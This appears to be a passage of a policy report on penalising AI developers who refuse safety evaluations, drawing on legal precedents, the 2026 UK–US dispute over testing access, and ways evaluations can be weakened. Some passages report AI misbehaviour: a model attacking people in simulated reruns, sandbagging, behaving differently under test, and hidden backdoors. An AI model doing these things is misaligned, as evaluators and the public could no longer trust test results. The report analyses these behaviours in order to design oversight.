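American states treat drivers as having agreed to alcohol testing by using the roads, and a driver who refuses can lose his licence. In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), a driver had refused a blood-alcohol test, telling the police, "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." The Supreme Court held that a state law allowing prosecutors to tell the jury about a refusal didn't violate the Fifth Amendment right not to testify against oneself. The state could lawfully have made him take the test, so letting him refuse but penalising him for refusing wasn't coercion. The police had warned Neville that he could lose his licence but not that his refusal could become evidence, and the Court did not consider this unfair.

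An AI company has an even weaker claim under the Fifth Amendment, because corporations have no right against self-incrimination. But Neville's refusal was strong evidence mainly because he explained it frankly, and a developer's lawyers are unlikely to do the same.

*Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) held that, after a lawful drink-driving arrest, a state may make it a crime to refuse a warrantless breath test but not a warrantless blood test. The Supreme Court reasoned that a breath test barely intrudes on the driver and reveals only the alcohol level, whereas a blood test pierces the skin and gives the police a sample that could reveal much more. The Court did not question suspending a driver's licence for refusing or using the refusal as evidence.

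Questioning a model through an interface is closer to a breath test, and taking a copy of its weights is closer to a blood test. Severe penalties are therefore easier to justify for refusing an interface test than for withholding the weights. Penalties for withholding them could start low and increase only after an independent official confirmed that evaluators needed the weights.

The police also have stronger grounds for a breath test than most AI evaluators would have for their tests. They request it after an arrest, when they already have reason to suspect the driver, while an AI authority might test every large model. They use an instrument of known accuracy and compare the reading with a legal limit. Until AI tests are as reliable, an authority that punishes refusal as severely as failure is relying mostly on the need for an incentive to submit.

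### The free-speech challenge

The First Amendment restricts laws that require official permission to speak, which lawyers call prior restraints. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program. The trial court treated his code as speech because researchers could read it and learn from it. People don't read a model's weights to learn what their author thinks. Mark and Scher add that even if weights were protected, courts would probably allow an approval system with enough procedural safeguards.

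A developer could reply that it chooses how its model answers, much as an editor chooses what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that some choices social media companies make about which posts to show are expression. Evaluators who ask a model about pathogens are judging the content of its answers, and courts are most suspicious of laws that depend on content. An official could use the same power to punish a company whose chatbot gives unwelcome political answers.

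A refusal rule is easier to defend than a rule about results, because the developer is restricted for withholding access and can end the restriction without changing anything the model says. This defence is convincing when the tests cover a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, but much less so when they cover political bias. Congress should therefore put the list in the statute. Mark and Scher expect such a system to need new legislation anyway, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such large powers under old laws.

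Quick access to a judge is the other safeguard. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because exhibitors could be left waiting too long for a court's decision. The Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. Under a similar rule for AI, the authority would have to justify its request for access, and the developer wouldn't have to prove that its model was safe.

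### The search-and-seizure challenge

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches also protects businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing firm turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the owner. But the inspector could have obtained a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that he had chosen the firm under a neutral plan. An AI authority could probably meet that standard by testing every model above a certain size.

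In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show their guest records to the police on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months, with no chance to get a neutral review of the demand before facing a penalty. Businesses in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, get less protection. Supporters of AI testing could argue that frontier AI belongs in this group because the models are as dangerous as guns. Opponents could answer that AI has no comparable history of regulation, and that the Court refused to add hotels to the group even though cities had long regulated them.

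Supporters can also cite *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which a New York mother lost her welfare payments after refusing a caseworker's home visit. The Court upheld the loss of payments partly because her refusal wasn't a crime and she lost only the benefit. But a welfare payment comes from the government, whereas a developer is selling its own product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling produce isn't a special benefit for which the government can demand the surrender of a constitutional right. It distinguished the raisins in that case from the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. A court that saw M as a dangerous product would be more willing to let the government attach conditions to its sale.

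A refusal rule would probably survive this challenge if it provided for prior review, but probably not if it punished developers on the spot. Prior review would also cause little delay in AI testing, since evaluators plan weeks ahead. M launches in June, so the procedure could run as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 April | The institute sends a written request stating its question, the access it needs and why less access wouldn't do |
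| 10 April | The developer accepts, objects to an evaluator or proposes another method, with reasons |
| 20 April | A judge or independent tribunal decides what access the developer must give |
| 1 May | If the developer still refuses, daily fines begin |
| 1 June | If it has not given access, it may not launch M until it does |

A developer with a good objection faces no penalty before someone neutral has heard it. If it gives access on 20 April, a three-week test ends about three weeks before the launch. A developer that refuses to the end is barred from launching, but can appeal while the bar is in force.

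Two months is too long to wait if M is already on sale and users report that it has helped them with a dangerous virus. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to suspend drivers' licences for 90 days, before any hearing, if they refused a breath test, because they could get a hearing as soon as they surrendered their licences. An AI authority could similarly suspend sales of M at once, provided that the developer got a hearing within days and the suspension ended if the authority couldn't justify its request.

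## What if the developer or its government is abroad?

A prompt hearing protects a developer that is free to hand over its model, but two American developers may not have been free to do so in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

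### Britain loses access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Only approved American organisations received it, and this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute when releasing a model (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to "a broader set of domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". Britain's Cabinet Office said the institute still collaborated closely with companies, including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

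AISI had suspended its riskiest cyber tests after its July incident, which could have been another reason to leave the institute out. But Jones reports that it tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week, so it could still take on a new model.

According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico published its report on 24 September and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed, but it isn't clear when the White House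 made the request or whether the request is why Britain didn't get Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, for the reversal and says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind.

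The institute soon made use of it. From 10 to 13 November it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, about a week before the launch, with the model's cyber safeguards off (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test was to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, has these results:

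| Model | Runs that broke in | Median cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | $168 |

Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, within two weeks of the launch, the British government learned of a large jump in hacking ability.

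The report covers only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. AISI has also continued to study Anthropic's older Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes simulated reruns of the July incident. The model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI would need access to Mythos 5.1 to find out whether the newer model does the same.

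### What the refusal says about Mythos 5.1

If a government orders every developer to refuse evaluation, developers of safe and dangerous models refuse equally often, so a refusal doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose instead that the order binds 80% of developers, and the other 20% behave as in the earlier example, refusing 60% of the time if their models are dangerous and 10% if they are safe. The overall refusal rate is then 92% for dangerous models and 82% for safe ones, and a refusal raises the probability of danger from 10% to 11%. Without the order, it would rise to 40%.

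A refusal would be more informative if Washington held back only the models that worried it most. The official described a policy for every new frontier model, which suggests that Washington was not being selective. But the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, so either the policy had exceptions or American agencies had already finished with that model.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have been hiding what Mythos 5.1 could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, describes the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. It also reports that METR tested the model and that its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Anthropic had therefore let at least one outside group test the model, though METR's work doesn't replace a British test of hacking ability.

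A developer could use a government's order not to share its model as an excuse to refuse evaluation, or even lobby for such an order. A foreign authority should therefore ask for the order's text and date. It should also ask whether the developer sought permission to share the model, because a developer that never did is partly responsible for the refusal.

### What a British refusal rule would have done

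Britain has no law that requires developers to submit models, so Anthropic broke none. If Britain had banned the sale of any product whose developer refused a test, the ban would have covered Mythos 5.1 from 1 September. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so it would have lost nothing.

A rule that covered the underlying model would have had a much larger effect. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use with stricter safeguards. British customers would have lost Fable 5.1 until the institute got access, probably for at least the 40 days that passed before the Telegraph reported the reversal. If Anthropic refused because of the White House request, it could have ended the ban only by defying an administration that had forced two Anthropic models offline in June.

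A rule could excuse developers that obey their own government, but it would have to define what counts as obeying. The June export controls were legally binding, and while they were in force Anthropic couldn't lawfully have let British testers use Mythos 5. In September the White House reportedly made only a request. A rule that excused only legal compulsion would have punished Anthropic for complying with a request that was risky to refuse. But if the rule excused every request, a friendly government could protect its companies from restriction just by asking them to refuse evaluation.

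It is hard to know whether a ban would have restored access sooner. It might have led Anthropic to press the White House to relent, or led the White House to retaliate against Britain. Britain regained access within weeks without being able to threaten a penalty, which suggests that allies can sometimes do without a refusal rule. But Britain has no guarantee that the access will last.

Officials in Washington had a legitimate reason to test first. If a model can find flaws in American networks, they would want to fix those flaws before more people can use it. That justifies a delay but not a permanent refusal. Trump's June order asks for up to 30 days of access before release. A three-week British test after that would bring the total to 51 days, but if both countries tested at the same time, they could finish within 30. Under its own rule, Britain could reasonably accept a foreign review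 as an excuse for 30 days and then expect an answer.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. It gave the company 20 days to answer. DeepSeek refused almost at once, replying that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called this reply completely unsatisfactory, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation.

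The order effectively banned the chatbot, because a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type. The Garante had not tested the model or found its answers dangerous. It acted partly on DeepSeek's silence, but it also rejected DeepSeek's claim not to operate in Italy, so the order was closer to an adverse inference than to a pure refusal rule.

The ban did not cut off all access to DeepSeek. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, a day before the order, but people who had already installed it could reportedly still use it. The website still opened for at least some Italians after the order, and the model's weights remained available for download.

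The Garante apparently announced no final decision in its investigation during 2025, but two other regulators won concessions from DeepSeek. Italy's competition authority had complained that DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and it closed that case around the end of 2025 after the company promised better warnings. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025 over privacy concerns and allowed them again about ten weeks later, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

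DeepSeek seems to have cooperated when a regulator wanted something specific that was cheap to provide. The Garante's questions could have led to more expensive demands, such as keeping Italians' data out of China. The app was free, so losing the Italian market cost DeepSeek little revenue. Its refusal made commercial sense whether or not it was misusing anyone's data.

A penalty on DeepSeek was still easier to justify than one on Anthropic would have been. DeepSeek was serving Italians, and as far as anyone knows it chose its own reply. It could have answered the questions and kept its right to argue in court that European law didn't apply, much as an athlete can give a sample under protest.

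### What access to a market is worth

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, 20% of it from the EU. The EU can fine it at most 3% of turnover, or €300 million, for refusing an evaluation. Exclusion from the EU would cost it €2 billion a year in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, because the developer would no longer pay to serve European customers, but it would probably still be well above the fine.

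A country that provides 0.5% of the developer's turnover has much less leverage, because exclusion would cost the developer only €50 million a year in sales. Copying the EU's €300 million fine wouldn't help, because that is six years of local sales, and a developer with no staff or property in the country would leave without paying. Unless a country can seize a foreign company's assets, a fine can't deter the company more than losing the market would.

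A test costs as much for a small market as for a large one. The table shows the highest chance of failing at which the developer would still submit. It assumes that a test costs the developer €30 million, that refusing or failing closes the market to it for a year, and that its loss equals the sales it would have made there.

| Market | Yearly sales | Highest chance, if failing closes only this market | Highest chance, if failing also closes the EU |
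|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €2 billion | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Medium-sized country (3% of turnover) | €300 million | 90% | 12% |
| Small country (0.5% of turnover) | €50 million | 40% | 1% |

The last column shows a problem that a small country can't solve by setting harsher penalties. If the country finds something dangerous and publishes the result, the EU may act on it too. A developer that submits to the evaluation risks losing €2.05 billion, while refusing loses it only €50 million, so it will refuse unless it is almost certain of passing. Regulators in a larger market could correct this by treating a refusal elsewhere as a reason to request their own test.

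Small countries could also act together. Ten countries that each account for 0.5% of the developer's turnover would together be worth €500 million a year to it. If they all accepted a single test, and the result didn't affect the developer's other markets, it would submit as long as it put its chance of failing below 94%. But each government would be tempted to leave the group and keep the model, because a ban also hurts its own users. For example, banning the best coding model would handicap a country's software companies, while the developer may barely notice the lost sales.

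Countries also have sources of leverage other than sales. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British courts have jurisdiction over its staff and offices there. The Netherlands is a small market for AI but has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Much of the leverage over China's auditors under the American audit-access law of 2020 came from the size of American capital markets.

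### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that many countries combine their leverage through an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards for overseeing AI. The organization would certify countries rather than companies or models, and each certified country would license and inspect its own developers.

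Trade would give countries a reason to join. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI inputs such as specialised chips to them. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so each new member would increase the pressure on countries outside the scheme. A government that refused to admit the organisation's inspectors would not be certified, so the scheme would apply the refusal rule to states.

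One of the models for the proposal is aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses governments against those standards. In January 2014 it downgraded India for weak oversight, which prevented Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. The FAA restored India's rating in April 2015, after the government strengthened its regulator. The downgrade penalized all Indian airlines, including well-run ones, but they could keep their existing flights and the government knew what it had to fix.

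Certifying countries has a practical advantage over testing models across borders. International inspectors would check whether a national regulator does its job, so they would seldom need a developer's weights or secrets. A government that won't send its best model to London might let foreign officials examine its inspection records. But certifying a country doesn't directly assess any one model. A competent regulator can miss a dangerous capability, and a careful developer may be based in a country with a poor regulator.

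The World Trade Organization (WTO) has ruled on a similar scheme. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. It objected that the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected, and turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country of origin was uncertified. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and the WTO upheld it in 2001.

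An AI scheme would probably be more likely to survive a WTO challenge if it accepted different kinds of regulation that worked equally well, and let developers in uncertified countries qualify by passing an approved test. But letting developers qualify this way would weaken the pressure on their governments, since the best companies could avoid the ban. The governments imposing the ban could instead rely on the WTO's exception for essential security interests, but rivals could use the same exception to justify their own restrictions. Even a WTO ruling may not settle a dispute, because the appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and the losing country can block the ruling by appealing.

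The import ban would also be hard to apply. A factory may use AI to design a part, schedule its machines or write its software, and customs officers can't see this in the finished product. A ban on everything an uncertified country produced with the help of AI could eventually cover most of its exports. Limiting the ban to AI services and to products that contain a model would be more practical but would put less pressure on the country.

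Rivalry between states is a more serious objection. The scheme would work best with the United States and China inside it, but each has reason to suspect that the other would use inspections to spy on it or slow it down. If both stayed out, the members would have to give up many of the strongest models and a large share of their trade. If one joined, the other could dismiss certification as a weapon against it, and the members' votes might follow their alliances, as votes on Iran have at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues expect such a regime to grow as countries agree on the risks and on minimum standards. That agreement is still some way off. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while President Trump argues that American developers should largely police themselves.

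### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition requires less of governments. Each accepts the other's test results but decides for itself whether to allow the product. The FDA and the EU have such an arrangement for drug factories. By July 2019 the FDA had recognized every member state's inspectorate as capable, so it can often rely on European inspections of European factories, though it can still send its own inspectors.

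If ten countries each required a separate €30 million test lasting three weeks, a developer would pay €300 million. Running the tests one after another would take 30 weeks, which may be much of a model's commercial life. A single test recognised by all ten countries would cost €30 million and take three weeks. Regulators could also learn more from a refusal, because the developer could no longer blame the burden of repeated testing.

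The disadvantage is that everyone depends on one evaluator. If a test misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time, two independent tests would both miss it only 4% of the time. Real tests share methods and blind spots, so a second one helps less than that, but it may still catch a mistake. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Several grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the European regulator insisted on its own review before allowing it to fly again.

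The British and American testing institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Britain now has more reason to be careful about relying on American results alone. Staff at the US testing centre have recently had to report informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants American models to sell abroad could press the centre to play down a problem, or could exaggerate one to punish a company it dislikes.

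An authority that recognises a foreign test result can trust it more easily if it can see how the result was produced. Britain could send its questions to the American centre, have two of its own evaluators present during the tests, and receive the transcripts with only the most dangerous details removed. The model would stay under American control throughout. If Washington refused even this, Britain would learn something about how far to trust American tests, but still very little about the model.

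### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose Britain orders a developer to provide access to a model by 1 May, and the United States forbids the developer from sharing it with foreigners before 1 July. The developer can't obey both. Chinese developers could face a similar conflict, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

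The US Supreme Court dealt with a conflict like this in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss company was suing for property that the American government had seized during the Second World War, and the trial court ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records. Handing them over would have been a crime under Swiss secrecy law, and the Swiss authorities intervened to prevent it. The Supreme Court held that the trial court shouldn't have dismissed the company's case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply and had not caused the obstacle. But it added that the trial judge might still draw inferences unfavourable to the company about particular events because the records were missing.

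This approach separates punishment from uncertainty and would also suit AI. Britain would have no good reason to fine a developer that had asked Washington for permission, shown the refusal to the British authority and offered whatever access remained lawful, because a fine can't make the developer do what its own government forbids. But M would still be untested, and British users would face the same risk whoever was to blame.

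Britain should then use the formula for how much evidence a restriction needs to decide whether to keep M off its market, and give the refusal almost no weight. If comparable models had proved safe and METR had tested M, Britain could let it launch and test it through the ordinary interface, as any customer can. If the latest comparable model had broken into a hardened network in every run, Britain could reasonably wait until July.

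European law offers a precedent for excusing companies in this position. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but the Commission may authorise a company to comply if not doing so would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. An AI authority could grant similar permission for a fixed period, publish it and review it when it expires. The developer would know how long it was excused, and the two governments would have a deadline for settling their dispute.

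## Can a developer accept testing and still hide the danger?

Accepting a weak test can leave a danger undiscovered just as refusing a test can, but refusal makes it obvious that the model is untested, while a weak test can give the developer a good result to show. A rule that penalises only outright refusal therefore encourages weak tests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer of model M thinks a thorough test has a 40% chance of finding something dangerous. Failing a test or refusing one would cost it $300 million, and a thorough test costs $30 million in staff time and delay. Submitting therefore has an expected cost of $150 million, half the cost of refusing. If the developer can instead offer evaluators two days with an ordinary chat window, at a cost of $2 million and with only a 4% chance of finding something dangerous, the expected cost falls to $14 million. Doubling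 the penalty for refusal wouldn't make the developer choose the thorough test.

The weak test catches only one dangerous model in ten. If 10% of models are dangerous, a clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to 9.1%, so the authority learns almost nothing.

The FDA deals with this problem by treating a limited inspection as a refused one. An AI rule would have to do the same, at a minimum, when a developer limits who the evaluators are, which version they test, how much they see, how long they have, or what they may publish.

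### What developers have allowed

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, records what nine developers had disclosed by early June 2026 about outside testing of their flagship models before release. The table shows these disclosures alongside the institute's 2025 comparison of eight developers.

| Developer | 2025 comparison | 2026 comparison |
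|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: the UK institute and Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: the UK institute |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine named groups, with at most three weeks' access | GPT-5.5: five named groups, with at most three weeks' access |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed groups, with up to five weeks' access | Gemini 3.1 Pro: three named groups, with at most three weeks' access |
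| Meta | Llama 4: no testing mentioned | Muse Spark: eight named groups |
| xAI | Grok 4: unnamed groups, with more than five weeks' access | Grok 4.1: no testing specified |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese government-linked academy | GLM-5: no testing commissioned |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No testing mentioned | No testing mentioned |
| Mistral | Not covered | No testing mentioned |

Five of the eight developers reported outside testing in 2025, and four of nine did in 2026. Some of the decline may reflect less reporting rather than less testing, since xAI answered the institute's 2025 questionnaire but not the next one, and much of the table depends on what developers chose to disclose. Meta and Google did become more open about who tests their models, but the longest period of access Google gave testers got shorter.

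The 2026 index found no mention of independent experts checking developers' own tests for dangerous abilities in any of the nine models. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports, but such checks are not yet a routine part of a launch.

### Choosing the version

A developer usually has several candidate versions of a model by the end of training, and it can give evaluators the one that looks safest. The best evidence of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures how much people like a model's answers. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

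*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it launched Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because each score is partly luck and the developer keeps the luckiest one. Singh and colleagues measured this by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

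LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much this matters. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and expects this gain to disappear as new votes arrive. It also says that any developer may test several versions, under rules it has published since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

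LMArena is probably right that the effect of luck fades on a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes. A danger test before launch has no such correction, because evaluators may run it only once. New votes also don't help if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released. A developer could use the same method on a safety test to get a low score for danger instead of a high one for quality.

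Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. For safety tests, the authority could also require a list of all candidate versions and let evaluators choose among them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) recommends that the EU test each model with and without its safeguards. Safeguards may stop a model from discussing pathogens without removing the detailed information it has learned about them. Evaluators would then need to confirm that the model on sale is the one they tested, and to test it again after any major change.

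### Choosing the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, or one with no expertise in the danger that most worries the developer. It can also stop hiring an evaluator that finds too many problems. The nine outside groups that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI included a team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. An authority would be very unlikely to choose that team as an independent check, though the investment doesn't show that the team was lenient.

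The EU's code of practice requires a developer to use independent evaluators unless its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is open to abuse, because qualified evaluators may well turn down a developer that offers two days for testing and a strict confidentiality agreement. The authority should therefore check the terms a developer offered before accepting that it could not find evaluators.

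Random selection from an approved list, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would stop developers from picking their own evaluators, but evaluators could still hope for a job at the company. Uuk proposes barring them from taking such a job for 12 months after an evaluation and requiring them to publicly declare their interests from the previous three years. Until August 2028, he would let people become evaluators straight from AI companies, because so few others are qualified.

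Illinois will forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and will bar developers from tying an auditor's payment to the result. But an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. An easier safeguard would be to require developers to announce when they drop an evaluator and why, as listed American companies must when they change auditors.

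### Limiting what evaluators see

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three Access Levels:

- At AL1, evaluators have black-box access before release, including to versions without training to refuse harmful requests. They also learn which risky topics the training data covered and what safeguards exist.
- At AL2, they have grey-box access and can retrain the model on their own data. The developer describes in detail how it ran its own tests.
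- At AL3, they have white-box access and can read the full transcripts of the developer's tests.

Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the EU code. In January 2026 they considered AL2 within reach for frontier companies, but outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. More information can't fully replace deeper access. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and evaluators who can only ask the model questions may never find that trigger.

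Limited access can weaken an evaluator's conclusions. In April 2025, METR wrote that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as Uuk quotes it. Sandbagging means deliberately performing badly. METR added that it had "limited access to information about the model" that it needed to interpret the results. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a good result from questions alone harder to trust.

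OpenAI has also given METR an attestation, a formal statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. METR couldn't check this against the underlying data. But if the law punishes false attestations, a developer that is hiding a bad result has to lie in writing or decline to sign. Signing takes almost no effort and reveals no trade secrets, so an honest developer has little reason to refuse. A developer's refusal would therefore be quite strong evidence that it is hiding something.

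Brundage and colleagues grade the audit as a whole, in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors get | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Long-running concealment and secret models |
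| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access and the right to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A law that required only "an independent audit" would allow AAL-1, where auditors trust most of what the company tells them. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch a company presenting only its favourable results, because auditors at that level rerun some of the company's tests themselves. These are expert judgements, and nobody has yet measured how often auditors at each level would detect cheating. In January 2026 the two highest levels weren't feasible, and AAL-3 looked possible by early 2027 only with heavy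 investment.

The audit fee matters less than the risk to the developer's secrets. M takes in $100 million a month, so a $1 million audit would cost about seven hours of revenue.

There should also be a penalty milder than a ban for developers that grant only partial access. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need may qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors likewise draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification. If M's developer withheld its training records, the auditors could tell readers of their report to assume that the data included dangerous virology. The developer could end that assumption by opening the records.

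### Running out the clock

The EU code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. That is one week more than the institute requested in the opening example. In the 2026 index, OpenAI and Google each reported a maximum of three weeks' continuous access, and Anthropic and Meta gave no figure.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They can use their existing tools to find obvious problems, but they will usually miss dangers that only a purpose-built test would reveal, such as an ability that appears only when the model works with specialised laboratory software.

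A minimum testing period isn't enough by itself, because a developer could spend half of it fixing broken logins. The period should start when the evaluators have working access and pause whenever the developer causes a delay. A longer period has a drawback even when the developer cooperates, because the model may change so much in four weeks that the early results no longer apply. To limit this problem, evaluators could spend most of the time on an early version and the last few days on the final one. OpenAI already gives outside groups access to both early and final versions.

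### Publishing only the good results

Suppose that M is dangerous and that any given test has a 20% chance of producing a warning. The developer commissions ten tests. On average two produce warnings, and there is only an 11% chance that all ten are clean. But there is a 99.4% chance that at least five are clean, and the developer can publish those five without mentioning the others.

How reassuring those five results should be depends on whether the public could have seen the rest. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, a safe model has a 2% chance of a false warning on each test, and the tests are independent.

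| What the public sees | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No tests | 10% |
| Five clean results, from a developer that ran only five tests | 3.9% |
| Five clean results, picked from ten tests | 9.9% |
| All ten results, including two warnings | 69% |

The developer has not published anything false, yet readers who believe it ran only five tests will underestimate the danger by more than half. If they saw all ten results, they would think the model was probably dangerous. Publishing only clean results misleads readers almost as much when the developer discloses that it ran more tests but withholds their results, since most readers won't do the calculation.

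Under their current contracts, developers could accept testing and still hide the danger. Outside groups needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-launch results on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its own report. Google wrote its own summary of the outside findings on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic let evaluators publish after a review in which it could redact their work. Requiring approval doesn't always lead to suppression, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. Some government testers also prefer to keep their findings private. But unless outsiders know which tests took place, they can't tell whether results are missing for a harmless reason or because leaving them out suited the developer.

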